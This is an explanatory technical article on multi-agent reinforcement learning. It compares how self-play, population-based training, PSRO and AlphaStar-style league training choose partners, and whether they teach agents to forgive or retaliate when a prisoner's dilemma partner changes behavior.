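# Training agents with varied and changing partners: does it teach tolerance or retaliation when a partner's behavior shifts?

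## What it means for a partner to change, and how an agent can respond

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program with a policy, a rule that picks its next action from what it has observed so far. Actions bring rewards, numbers that score the result for that agent, and training gradually adjusts the policy towards actions that brought higher rewards. The policy is usually a neural network, so training changes the network's weights. Experience is divided into episodes, such as a full game of chess or a hundred rounds of a trading game, and the agent starts afresh in each one.

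Learning alongside other agents is harder than learning alone. Each agent is looking for a best response, the policy that earns the most against its co-players' current policies. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that methods built for a single learner suffice while the co-players are not learning. Once a co-player's policy changes, the policy the agent has learned may no longer be the best response.

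A common way to keep an agent from depending on one co-player's habits is to train it against many different ones. Whether this also prepares it for a single partner who changes is a separate question. An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner may lose out, while one that retaliates may ruin a good relationship for no reason. A very small game is enough to quantify both risks.

### The prisoner's dilemma after one mistake

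In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Repeating the game changes the reasoning because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds.

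Two probabilities describe many standard strategies for the repeated game. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call them reciprocity, the chance of cooperating if the co-player cooperated in the previous round, and forgiveness, the chance of cooperating if it defected. Always-cooperate is (1, 1) and always-defect is (0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the co-player's last move, is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat also has a reciprocity of 1, but its forgiveness is above zero, such as one third. Grim trigger cooperates until the co-player first defects and then defects forever, so these two probabilities can't describe it.

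Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat but defects by accident in round 3. The table shows the next few rounds for each of five agents (C for cooperate, D for defect), assuming no further accidents.

| Agent's strategy | Agent, rounds 1–8 | Partner, rounds 1–8 | Agent's payoff per round thereafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C C C | C C D C C C C C | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving at its second chance | C C C D C C C C | C C D C D C C C | 3 |
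| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C D C D | C C D C D C D C | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D D D | C C D C D D D D | 1 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D D D | C D D D D D D D | 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous in the early 1980s, attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it answers defection, it returns to cooperation when the other player does, and it is easy to read. The tit-for-tat row is therefore surprising, because two copies of the strategy never recover from this single accident and instead take turns defecting. If accidents keep happening, their average score falls further, to 2.25, which is what two players would average if they chose their moves by tossing coins. A generous player with forgiveness of one third ends the cycle after two retaliations on average. Two players using Pavlov, a strategy that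 cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise, also recover, defecting together once before they resume cooperation. Pavlov does badly against constant defectors, though, because it returns to cooperation every other round.

### Between partners, over training, within an episode

The partner in the table slipped once but kept its policy. "Varied partners" can also mean partners with different policies, as in an experiment by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In half the episodes, the co-player followed a fixed rule drawn at random, made of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the other half, the co-player was another learning agent.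 Agents were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

Partners that follow fixed rules differ from one another, so an agent may meet a forgiving one in this episode and a stingy one in the next, but each keeps to its rule until the episode ends. Learning co-players also vary over training, because their weights change from one batch of episodes to the next. Within an episode, however, the agent experiences a co-player from a later stage of training as a different partner rather than as one that has changed.

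A trained agent experiences a policy shift only when its partner changes policy within an episode, for example by playing one policy for fifty rounds and another for the remaining fifty. The usual ways of choosing training partners (populations, response oracles, leagues) mostly do not produce such shifts, and they may even teach the wrong habit. If every training partner keeps the same policy for the whole episode, the agent can do well by identifying its partner early and never reconsidering.

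A partner's behavior can change while its policy stays the same. A tit-for-tat partner that starts defecting because the agent defected is still following the same rule, so Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as a stationary strategy. The learning agents of Weis and colleagues also adapt in context within an episode, meaning that the network's weights stay fixed but its behavior changes as the record of play grows. Their training mix therefore included partners whose behavior changed during an episode, but in response to the agent's own play. A partner that changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's play is a different case, even if the agent sees the same sequence of moves.

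In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must work with teammates it has not trained with. Many methods for this keep a list of teammate types and a probability for each, and *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) notes that they typically assume a teammate's type is constant. After a long run of evidence for one type, the probabilities of the others are close to zero. If the teammate then switches to one of those types, the agent can take a long time to recognize the change, and it never will if the new type's probability is exactly zero.

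One remedy is to detect the change with a separate mechanism. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) tests this in a cooking game, where an agent worked with one set of partners for five episodes and another set for the next five, without being told when the swap would come. The agent carried its observations from one episode to the next, so it experienced the ten episodes as one long interaction. It succeeded 43.5% of the time, against 55.3% with partners that stayed the same; two comparison agents managed about 12%. The researchers gave the agent a hand-written check on its own reward to detect the swap, which it had not learned to notice itself. When the check fired, the agent wiped its record of play and started exploring again. Training with varied partners helped here by enabling the agent to get to know a new partner quickly.

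### Slips, experiments, learning and real switches

When a cooperative partner defects for the first time, several things may be going on. It may have slipped: Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat noise as random error in carrying out a choice. It may be exploring, that is, trying an action to find out what happens, as learning agents have to do. Learning may have moved its policy a little, with more to come. Or it has switched on purpose, because it has spotted an advantage or its goals have changed. (The agent may also have misread a cooperative move, in which case the partner did nothing at all.)

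A single defection rarely shows whether a partner has slipped or changed for good. Suppose a partner slips in 5% of rounds and, in any round, has a 1% chance of switching permanently to defection. After the first defection, a slip is about five times as likely as a switch, so the chance that the partner has really changed is roughly one in six. That chance rises to about 80% after a second defection in a row and about 99% after a third. The agent can therefore be nearly certain after waiting two more rounds. In each round that it cooperates while the partner defects, it gets 0 points instead of the 1 it would get by defecting too. Retaliating at once makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a tit-for-tat partner that merely slipped will soon defect again in reply.

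Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, built a program on this idea. It infers rules for how the other player behaves, such as "cooperates whenever I did". When a move breaks a rule that has so far held without exception, the program keeps the rule at first. If the same violation recurs several times within a short stretch, it revises the rule and plans its moves accordingly. In a 2005 competition with 165 entries, where one move in ten went wrong at random, seven of the program's nine versions finished in the top ten, while tit-for-tat came 33rd. The method relies on opponents having clear, mostly deterministic habits, as hand-written programs tend to. It would find far fewer reliable rules when playing a neural network that randomizes its moves.

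A partner can also change for the better. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a partner that cooperates a quarter of the time, whatever the agent does. The agent's best response is to always defect, which earns an average of 2 points per round. If the partner then switches to tit-for-tat, an algorithm that ignores change keeps defecting and gets 1 point per round, when cooperating would earn 3. Other algorithms in their survey discount old observations, prepare for a known set of opponents, or keep a model of the partner and revise it. The most elaborate also model what the partner believes about the agent. Each relies on assumptions about how partners change and performs worse when those assumptions are wrong.

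### Measuring tolerance

Agents' tolerance can be compared by how they respond when a partner makes one unusual move after a stretch of mutual cooperation. The first measure is how much more likely the agent is to defect in the next round than it would have been anyway. The second is how long the retaliation lasts. The third is whether cooperation returns, measured for example by the share of episodes that end with both players cooperating. The fourth is exploitability, or how much a partner could gain by deliberately abusing the agent's tolerance.

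The first three depend on what the partner does after its odd move, so a test has to specify what that is. In the table below, the partner defects once and then cooperates whatever the agent does. The last column instead allows any partner behavior and gives the most a partner could earn per round against the agent in the long run. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row.

| Agent's strategy | Chance of defecting next round | Average rounds of retaliation | Cooperation returns | Most a partner can earn per round |
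|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | yes | 5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | 0 | yes | 4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one third) | 2/3 | 2/3 | yes | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | yes | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | no end | no | 3 |

Without the last column, always-cooperate would look like the ideal partner, because it has a perfect record on every other measure. But it earns nothing against a constant defector. Tit-for-two-tats has a less obvious weakness. A partner that defects every other round never triggers its retaliation, and averages 4 points a round while the agent averages 1.5. Au and Nau recall that an entry called Tester, which may defect every other move, beat tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament. A training method that makes agents more forgiving may have only made them easier to exploit, and only the last column would show it.

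The forgiveness is set at one third because that is the most an agent can forgive before a partner gains by defecting occasionally. A partner that defects once against a generous agent immediately gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). In the next round, the agent retaliates with a probability of one minus its forgiveness, and the partner loses 3 points if it does. When forgiveness is one third, the partner's expected loss is 2 points, which equals its gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula for generous tit-for-tat also gives one third at these payoffs, although the entry's text gives 25%.

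Researchers usually measure a neural network agent's exploitability by freezing its weights and training a new co-player against it, because they can't calculate it from a pair of probabilities. Weis and colleagues did this with an agent that had learned to adapt to whatever fixed rule its partner followed. The new co-player learned to push the agent into lopsided cooperation and take the larger share of the reward. This test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better-trained co-player might have taken more.

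### Why the kind of game matters

An agent that always defects is not retaliating when it defects after a partner's odd move, because it would have defected anyway. Retaliation requires cooperation that can be withdrawn, and games differ a good deal in how much of it there is. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark that covers the whole range, from zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to games in which all players share one reward. A large majority of its games are mixed-motive cases between these two extremes.

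In a zero-sum game, the agent tries to beat its opponent both before and after the opponent changes. Experiments with these games are useful for showing whether an agent notices a change and how fast it adjusts, but they involve no goodwill that the agent could keep up or withdraw. With a shared reward, harming the partner also harms the agent, so an agent that maximizes reward has no motive to retaliate. When the cooking agent did worse after its partners changed, it had lost its coordination with them, and nothing suggests that it was retaliating. Shared-reward games test whether an agent can adapt to a change when adapting is clearly the right response.

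Mixed-motive games such as the prisoner's dilemma give an agent a real choice between patience and punishment. Either can lower its reward, so what it does is evidence of what training taught it. Melting Pot tests trained agents with partners they never met in training, and its main measure is the average reward the trained agents collect. That score alone can mislead, even in mixed-motive games. Depending on the partners, an agent might earn a good average by forgiving them or by punishing them until they cooperate, and you have to check its moves to tell which it did.

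## How population training, response oracles and leagues choose partners

Methods for training with varied partners all repeat the same three steps of picking co-players, playing episodes with them, and adjusting the learner's weights. They differ in where the co-players come from and how often each one is chosen.

### Self-play

The easiest co-player to obtain is the learner itself, because nobody has to write or collect opponents. In the simplest form of self-play, one network controls both sides of the game. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses two agents. One adapts while the other's policy stays frozen, and then they swap roles. In both forms, the opponent improves along with the learner, but at any point in training the learner faces only one opponent, playing in one way.

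A learner that keeps adapting to its current opponent can go in circles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which strategies often form loops where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A learner that has mastered A will move to C to beat A, then to B to beat C, and then back to A, even though each step improves its play against the current opponent.

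Fictitious self-play breaks the loop by keeping all the earlier versions and drawing each opponent from them uniformly at random. In two-player zero-sum games, the uniform mixture of these versions converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Late in training, however, most of the earlier versions are so weak that the learner beats them nearly every time and learns little.

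### Populations that copy their better members

Population-based training began as a method for tuning training runs, not for choosing partners. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) used it for machine translation as well as games. A group of networks trains in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that ordinary training does not learn). The algorithm periodically measures each network's performance and, once the network has trained long enough since its last change, compares it with the rest of the group. In the "exploit" step, a network that lags behind gets the weights and hyperparameters of a better one. In the "explore" step, the algorithm randomly alters the copied hyperparameters, and training continues.

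If the networks all play the same game, they can also serve as one another's partners. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Each agent played five-minute training matches with one teammate against two opponents. At the start of each match, the program drew these other players from the current population and favored those of similar skill, which it estimated with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Matching by skill was meant to keep the outcome uncertain, because an agent learns little from a match it is sure to win or lose.

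The program also periodically estimated each agent's chance of beating another from the population. Using a 70% win probability as the threshold, it replaced the losing agent's policy, hyperparameters and internal rewards (the points an agent learns from, given for events such as capturing a flag) with those of the better agent. Each copied setting then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent had to play 1,000 games before its settings could change again.

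Copying reduces variety. An agent that has just received another's policy plays the same way as the other agent. The random alterations affect only its rewards and training settings, so the two start to play differently only through further training. A population of 30 may therefore contain far fewer than 30 ways of playing. Agents that train together can become alike even without copying. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that in games with a shared reward, training a population together encourages its members to play the same way.

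### Frozen partners at several levels of skill

Strouse and colleagues' alternative, fictitious co-play, trains the partners separately. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. An agent trained by self-play settles on one convention and never learns to cope with the other. Agents trained separately may settle on different ones, so a learner that practices with all of them has to handle both.

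The researchers first trained 32 agents by self-play in a cooking game. The agents differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers saved each agent three times: before training, when it reached half of its final reward, and at the end. This produced 96 partners, ranging in skill from untrained to expert. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn uniformly from this set, keeping the partners' weights frozen. If all 96 were equally likely, a third of the new agent's episodes were with an untrained partner.

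Freezing the partners matters because two agents that learn together can adjust to each other over thousands of episodes. Strouse and colleagues wanted the learner to do all the adjusting, as an assistant should with a person. The learner coordinated better with unfamiliar agents and with people than agents trained in the other ways they tried. It meets the same partner as a beginner and as an expert, but only in separate episodes, so it never works with a beginner who learns the kitchen halfway through, as a human novice might.

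### The PSRO loop

Instead of drawing partners uniformly, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculate how much weight to give each one. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. An "oracle" is any procedure that finds a best response, usually reinforcement learning. PSRO repeats the following steps.

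1. Start with a small collection of policies for each player, typically a single policy that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Give the table to a meta-solver, an algorithm that returns a mixture, meaning a probability for each policy in the collection.
4. Train a new policy against this mixture. For each episode, draw one opponent policy according to the probabilities and keep it fixed.
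5. Add the new policy to the collection, fill in the missing entries in the table, and return to step 3.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The collection starts with Rock alone, and the meta-solver computes a Nash equilibrium of the current payoff table.

| Round | Collection | What the payoff table holds | Mixture | Best response |
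|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock draws with itself | all Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper beats Rock | all Paper | Scissors |
| Afterwards | Rock, Paper, Scissors | each beats one and loses to one | one third each | nothing gains |

After two rounds, the collection is complete and the mixture is the equilibrium of the full game. A meta-solver that gave every policy equal weight would have made the round 2 mixture half Rock and half Paper. Paper averages 0.5 against that mixture, Scissors 0 and Rock −0.5, so the loop would have added Paper a second time and gained no new policy. Lanctot and colleagues criticize fictitious play for this, since it can keep generating the same best responses.

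Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ in how they weight opponents. Weighting all earlier policies equally gives fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the newest finished policy gives iterated best response, in which each new policy only has to beat the last one. Putting all the weight on the opponent that is currently learning gives independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Taking the weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table gives the double oracle algorithm of 2003, on which PSRO builds.

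Standard PSRO keeps the opponents' mixture fixed while the new policy trains. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes the environment stationary from the learner's side, so standard single-agent methods apply. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) extends this argument with Kuhn's theorem. According to the theorem, if a player remembers everything it has seen and done, drawing one fixed policy at random and keeping the draw secret is equivalent to using a single policy whose action probabilities depend on the record of play.

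In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a mixture of half always-cooperate and half always-defect is equivalent to one partner that tosses a coin in the first round and then repeats the same move until the end. The learner can tell which kind of partner it has after one round, and it never sees a partner switch from cooperating to defecting. Adding more fixed policies to the mixture gives the learner more partners to tell apart, but a sequence of moves that none of those policies can produce still never occurs in training.

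### Meta-solvers when both players can gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same expected payoff from every equilibrium, so it matters little which one a meta-solver finds. In general-sum games, where both players can gain or lose together, payoffs can vary widely between equilibria, and the one the solver finds affects which policies the loop discovers next.

This example uses a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and assumes that only three policies exist. The table gives the total payoff for the policy in each row.

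| | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If the collection starts with always-cooperate, the best response is always-defect, which scores 50 points. In the second round, the only equilibrium of the two-policy table is for both players to defect. The best response to a defector is also to defect, so the loop stops there with 10 points each. Two tit-for-tat players would get 30 each, and that is also an equilibrium, but the loop never adds tit-for-tat to the collection. No meta-solver could have changed this, because always-defect outscores tit-for-tat against every mixture of these two partners, and reciprocating is only an advantage once the collection contains a policy that reciprocates.

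Now suppose that the collection contains tit-for-tat and always-defect. If the solver settles on the equilibrium where both players defect, the best response is again always-defect, by 10 points to 9. But if the solver reserves a 10% share for tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat becomes the better response, averaging 11.1 points against the mixture to always-defect's 10.4. The break-even share is only one in seventeen, or about 6%, because tit-for-tat scores one point less than always-defect against a defector but sixteen more against a tit-for-tat player.

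Lanctot and colleagues proposed reserving a share of this kind. They warned that responses to equilibrium strategies will "overfit to a specific equilibrium" in general-sum games and in games with more than two players. Their meta-solvers therefore spread a fixed exploration share evenly over the collection, which guarantees every policy a minimum probability. Later solvers use other methods for the same purpose, according to the 2024 survey by Bighashdel and colleagues. Some blend the equilibrium with a uniform mixture or with the targets of earlier rounds, and one stops the equilibrium search early, once the players have little left to gain by deviating.

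Even with a minimum probability, the result can depend on which equilibrium the solver picks. When the collection contains only tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium, since everybody gets 30 whatever the proportions. But always-defect becomes the best response when tit-for-tat's share falls below five ninths, so a solver that picks a mixture below that threshold introduces a defector, while one that picks a mixture above it leaves the collection cooperative.

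Lanctot and colleagues also warn that, in zero-sum games, a response to equilibrium strategies may not generalize to situations that equilibrium play never reaches. The warning applies at least as well to cooperation. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all earn 30 against a partner that plays tit-for-tat without mistakes. Because the partner never defects first, the score doesn't favor a forgiving policy over an unforgiving one. How the agent responds to an unprovoked defection then depends on its initial weights, or on what it learned while it and its partners were still making random moves.

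### PSRO in 2026

Recent work on PSRO is mostly about reducing computation. Standard PSRO trains a separate best response for every player in every round. The payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 10,000 for four. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce the computation needed for training by recording one batch of episodes in which all players follow the current mixture, then computing everyone's best response from that batch. A fixed batch may not show what happens after moves that the current policies seldom make, so one version perturbs the policies during recording. This exposes the learner to some unusual behavior, but it is meant to widen the data, not to imitate a partner who changes.

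Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any meta-solver that uses only the payoff table of the current collection, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every policy in the game. Their method trains several candidate responses against different mixtures and estimates how exploitable the collection would be after adding each. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent policy it trained to make that estimate.

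Some of these methods now use language models. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to rewrite the meta-solver's code over many generations, keeping the versions that produced less exploitable play. They allowed the solver that picks training opponents to differ from the one that picks the final mixture, whereas standard PSRO uses one solver for both. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model serves as the oracle and writes the best response as a readable program instead of training a neural network. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies PSRO to the search for problem-solving heuristics and notes that practical versions often draw one strategy from the mixture and use it for a whole iteration.

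Most of this work is on zero-sum or otherwise competitive games, so the difficulties with general-sum games that Lanctot and colleagues raised in 2017 have received less attention than speed. None of these changes adds a partner that switches policies partway through an episode. An earlier variant, in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022), adapts the opponent's mixture while the best response is still training, but this only changes how likely each policy is to be drawn for the next episode.

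### League training in AlphaStar

In league training, all the agents learn continuously instead of in separate rounds as in PSRO. They regularly save frozen copies of themselves to a growing archive, the league, and also draw opponents from it. AlphaStar's league had twelve learning agents, four for each of StarCraft's three playable races, and created almost 900 players in 44 days. All twelve began from networks trained to imitate human games. Main agents are meant for use, and the two kinds of exploiter are trained to find weaknesses. The details below come from the Methods section of Vinyals and colleagues' article.

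| Agent type | Number | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their earlier versions if it wins too rarely | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | Every time |
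| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | 25% of the time |

In the article's main text, main exploiters play only the current main agents, but in the Methods, an exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games also trains against earlier and weaker versions of those agents, because it would learn little from losing constantly. Resetting the exploiters keeps them from becoming good all-round players. A strategy that beats only the main agents is still useful because it exposes a weakness that they then have to fix. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that having three agent types significantly increases the computation needed for training.

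To choose among past players, the league uses prioritized fictitious self-play. Let w be the learner's current chance of beating a given opponent. The probability of drawing opponent B is

P(B) = f(w of B) / (sum of f(w) over all candidates)

where f is a weighting function. The default is f(w) = (1 − w)^p, where a larger p concentrates play more heavily on the hardest opponents. An opponent that the learner always beats gets no games at all. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use f(w) = w(1 − w), which favors opponents of about equal strength. The table shows the share of games for three opponents under each rule.

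| Weighting | Learner wins 90% | Learner wins 50% | Learner wins 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − w | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − w)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| w(1 − w) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

League training concentrates on hard opponents because successful exploits are rare. If opponents were drawn uniformly from 900 players, a single exploiter would appear in about 0.1% of games, and the learner could lose all of them with little effect on its average result. Vinyals and colleagues describe the default rule as a smooth approximation to maximizing the worst result instead of the average one. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) draws a similar contrast between a league's main agent, which has to beat everyone in the population, and PSRO, which trains against a subset selected by game theory.

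This rule suits a game with a winner and a loser, but its effect in a mixed-motive game is less obvious. Suppose a designer replaced the chance of winning with the average reward and favored the partners with whom the learner earns least. In the prisoner's dilemma those are the constant defectors, against whom nobody can average more than 1 point per round. Because the learner can't improve on that, they would keep their high priority forever, and it would practice mostly with partners who never repay cooperation. That seems a poor way to teach tolerance, although the league was not designed to teach it.

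Frozen league players keep the same policy for the whole game, but an opponent that was still learning could change slightly in mid-game. The machines running the training games fetched updated weights every ten seconds, while a game lasts around ten minutes. This is strictly a policy shift, but a tiny one, since ten minutes is about one six-thousandth of the 44 days of training. Main agents also vary from game to game, because part of their training rewards them for following a build order (a sequence of early constructions) drawn at random from human games.

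### Mixed pools of scripted and learning partners

A designer can also write some partners by hand, or generate them from a formula, and combine them with agents that are still learning. Scripted partners need no training and can cover behavior that no learner would settle on, such as cooperating mainly with those who defect. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Weis and colleagues used a pool that was half scripted and half learning. Without the scripted half, their agents ended up defecting against each other.

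The researchers drew each scripted partner's five probabilities of cooperating uniformly between 0 and 1. Any rule of this form can appear in the pool, but recognizable strategies rarely do. A partner whose four responses to the previous round are all within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's turns up about once in 10,000 draws. Most partners are erratic, and a defection after several rounds of cooperation is not unusual. An agent trained with this pool can learn to estimate its partner's habits over many rounds, but it gets little practice with a reliable partner that suddenly becomes unreliable.

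The learning partners adapt to the agent's play during an episode, but their weights change only between batches, so they too keep one policy for all 100 rounds.

### What each method varies

| Method | Partner in each episode | Variety between partners | Change over training | Policy shift within an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The current learner, or one rival | None | Yes | No |
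| Fictitious self-play | Any earlier version, all equally likely | Versions of one agent | Yes, as the archive grows | No |
| Population-based training (Capture the Flag) | Current agents of similar skill | Yes, though copying reduces it | Yes | No |
| Fictitious co-play | Frozen agents, all equally likely | Yes, in conventions and skill | No | No |
| PSRO | A frozen policy drawn from the meta-solver's mixture | Yes | Yes, from round to round | No |
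| League training (AlphaStar) | Current agents and frozen copies, mostly the hard ones | Yes | Yes | Only tiny weight updates |
| Mixed pool | Random scripts and current learners | Yes | Only the learners | No |

The last column describes how each method assigns partners, but a partner following a single policy can also change its behavior within an episode. If both players know that a prisoner's dilemma ends after ten rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, when it is too late to retaliate. This scores 32 points instead of 30. A response oracle with enough training should find this policy, and exploiters are trained to find such openings. The learner then faces a partner that cooperates until it suddenly defects. PSRO and leagues can therefore produce partners that change within an episode, but they select changes that raise the partner's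 score, often by lowering the learner's. They don't select for slips or changes made for unrelated reasons, so the learner may come to treat any sudden defection as an attack.

Any method that draws partners from a collection could supply the missing kind of change with a small addition. It would replace the partner with a second draw at a random round, without telling the learner. Ten fixed policies would provide 90 different switches, including changes to better partners and to worse ones.

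## Theory: when tolerance pays, and the limits on learning it

However the partners are supplied, training pushes the learner towards the responses that earned more reward on average. If most partners that defected unexpectedly went straight back to cooperating, the agent should learn to be patient, because patience earned more. If most of them kept defecting, it should learn to retaliate. This argument rests on assumptions that real training may not meet.

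### From average reward to a best response

Training aims to maximize a policy's average return, which is the total reward in an episode averaged over partners that appear with fixed probabilities. The agent observes the record of play but not which partner it has. Suppose 600 training episodes reach the same point: both players have cooperated for ten rounds, and then the partner defects. In 500 of these episodes the defection is a slip, and in the other 100 it is the start of permanent defection. Because the record is the same in all 600, the agent has to respond to them in the same way. The response that raises the average return most is the one with the highest total return over all 600 episodes.

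A statistician who put the chance of a slip at five in six would choose the same response. In general, the best action after a record h is the one that maximizes

sum over partners θ of P(θ | h) × (expected future reward from that action with θ)

Here P(θ | h) is proportional to partner θ's frequency in training times the probability that θ would have made the partner's moves in h. The agent's own moves drop out because it chose them without knowing θ. This is Bayes' rule, but the network need not apply it explicitly because the training episodes already contain each kind of partner in the right proportion. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe such training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". They study memory-based meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one in context. For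 an agent with varied co-players, each partner is a task.

The agent also needs enough memory to retain what matters in the record, and training has to find the best available policy. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states these two conditions as a sufficiently expressive model and an optimizer that finds the global optimum. Ortega and colleagues concede that the second is a very strong assumption. The mix of partners must also stay fixed, as it does in fictitious co-play and within a single round of PSRO, but not in a population or a league.

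If all of this holds, the trained policy is a best response to the training distribution. Its tolerance depends on how often unexpected defections were harmless in training, and on how much reward each response lost when they weren't.

### What trained networks remember

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the Bayesian claim on 14 tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks, such as estimating the odds of a loaded die from its rolls, and four were choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps, with new odds drawn at the start. They trained ten networks per task, and the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal Bayesian solution. This is good evidence for small tasks, but the slot machines didn't react to the player, and the odds never changed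 during an episode.

Ortega and colleagues also examined what such a network keeps in memory by training one to predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The optimal predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far, not their order. After t tosses, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (heads + 1) / (t + 2). The trained network's memory had a very similar structure to the optimal predictor's.

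Suppose heads stands for cooperation, and a partner cooperates 50 times and then defects five times in a row. The formula gives a 51/57 chance, about 89%, that it will cooperate next, the same as if the five defections had been scattered through the game. This estimate is correct if every partner has a fixed rate of cooperation. Training only with such partners doesn't reward a network for tracking the order of moves, so the network could be slow to respond to a real switch. This slowness is hard to distinguish from tolerance by observing the network's behavior.

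### Records that never occur in training

A record that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the average return, so the argument doesn't determine how the agent should respond to it. That is why forgiving and unforgiving policies earned the same return with a tit-for-tat partner that never made a mistake. Bayes' rule can't be used to infer the partner from such a record either, because the record has zero probability under every partner in the distribution, so the formula divides zero by zero.

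The agent's behavior then depends on how its network generalizes from records it treats as similar. Ortega and colleagues make this point about any input that never occurred in training, especially episodes longer than those in training. They list generalization beyond the training tasks as an open problem, and in 2019 they knew of no adequate formal language for describing which tasks would produce it.

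Training constrains the response to rare records almost as weakly. If a record comes up in one episode in 10,000 and the wrong response loses 18 points, the mistake lowers the average return by 0.0018 points, which training could easily fail to correct.

Random slips fill part of the gap. Wolfe and Plotkin keep every probability of cooperating strictly between 0 and 1 in their model of learning populations, so any sequence of moves can occur. But slips mostly produce isolated defections. If a reliable partner slips in 5% of rounds, the chance that it defects in all of five given consecutive rounds is about three in ten million. An agent trained only with such partners would have practiced forgiving single defections but have almost no experience of a partner that has really changed.

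### Ten rounds after a first defection

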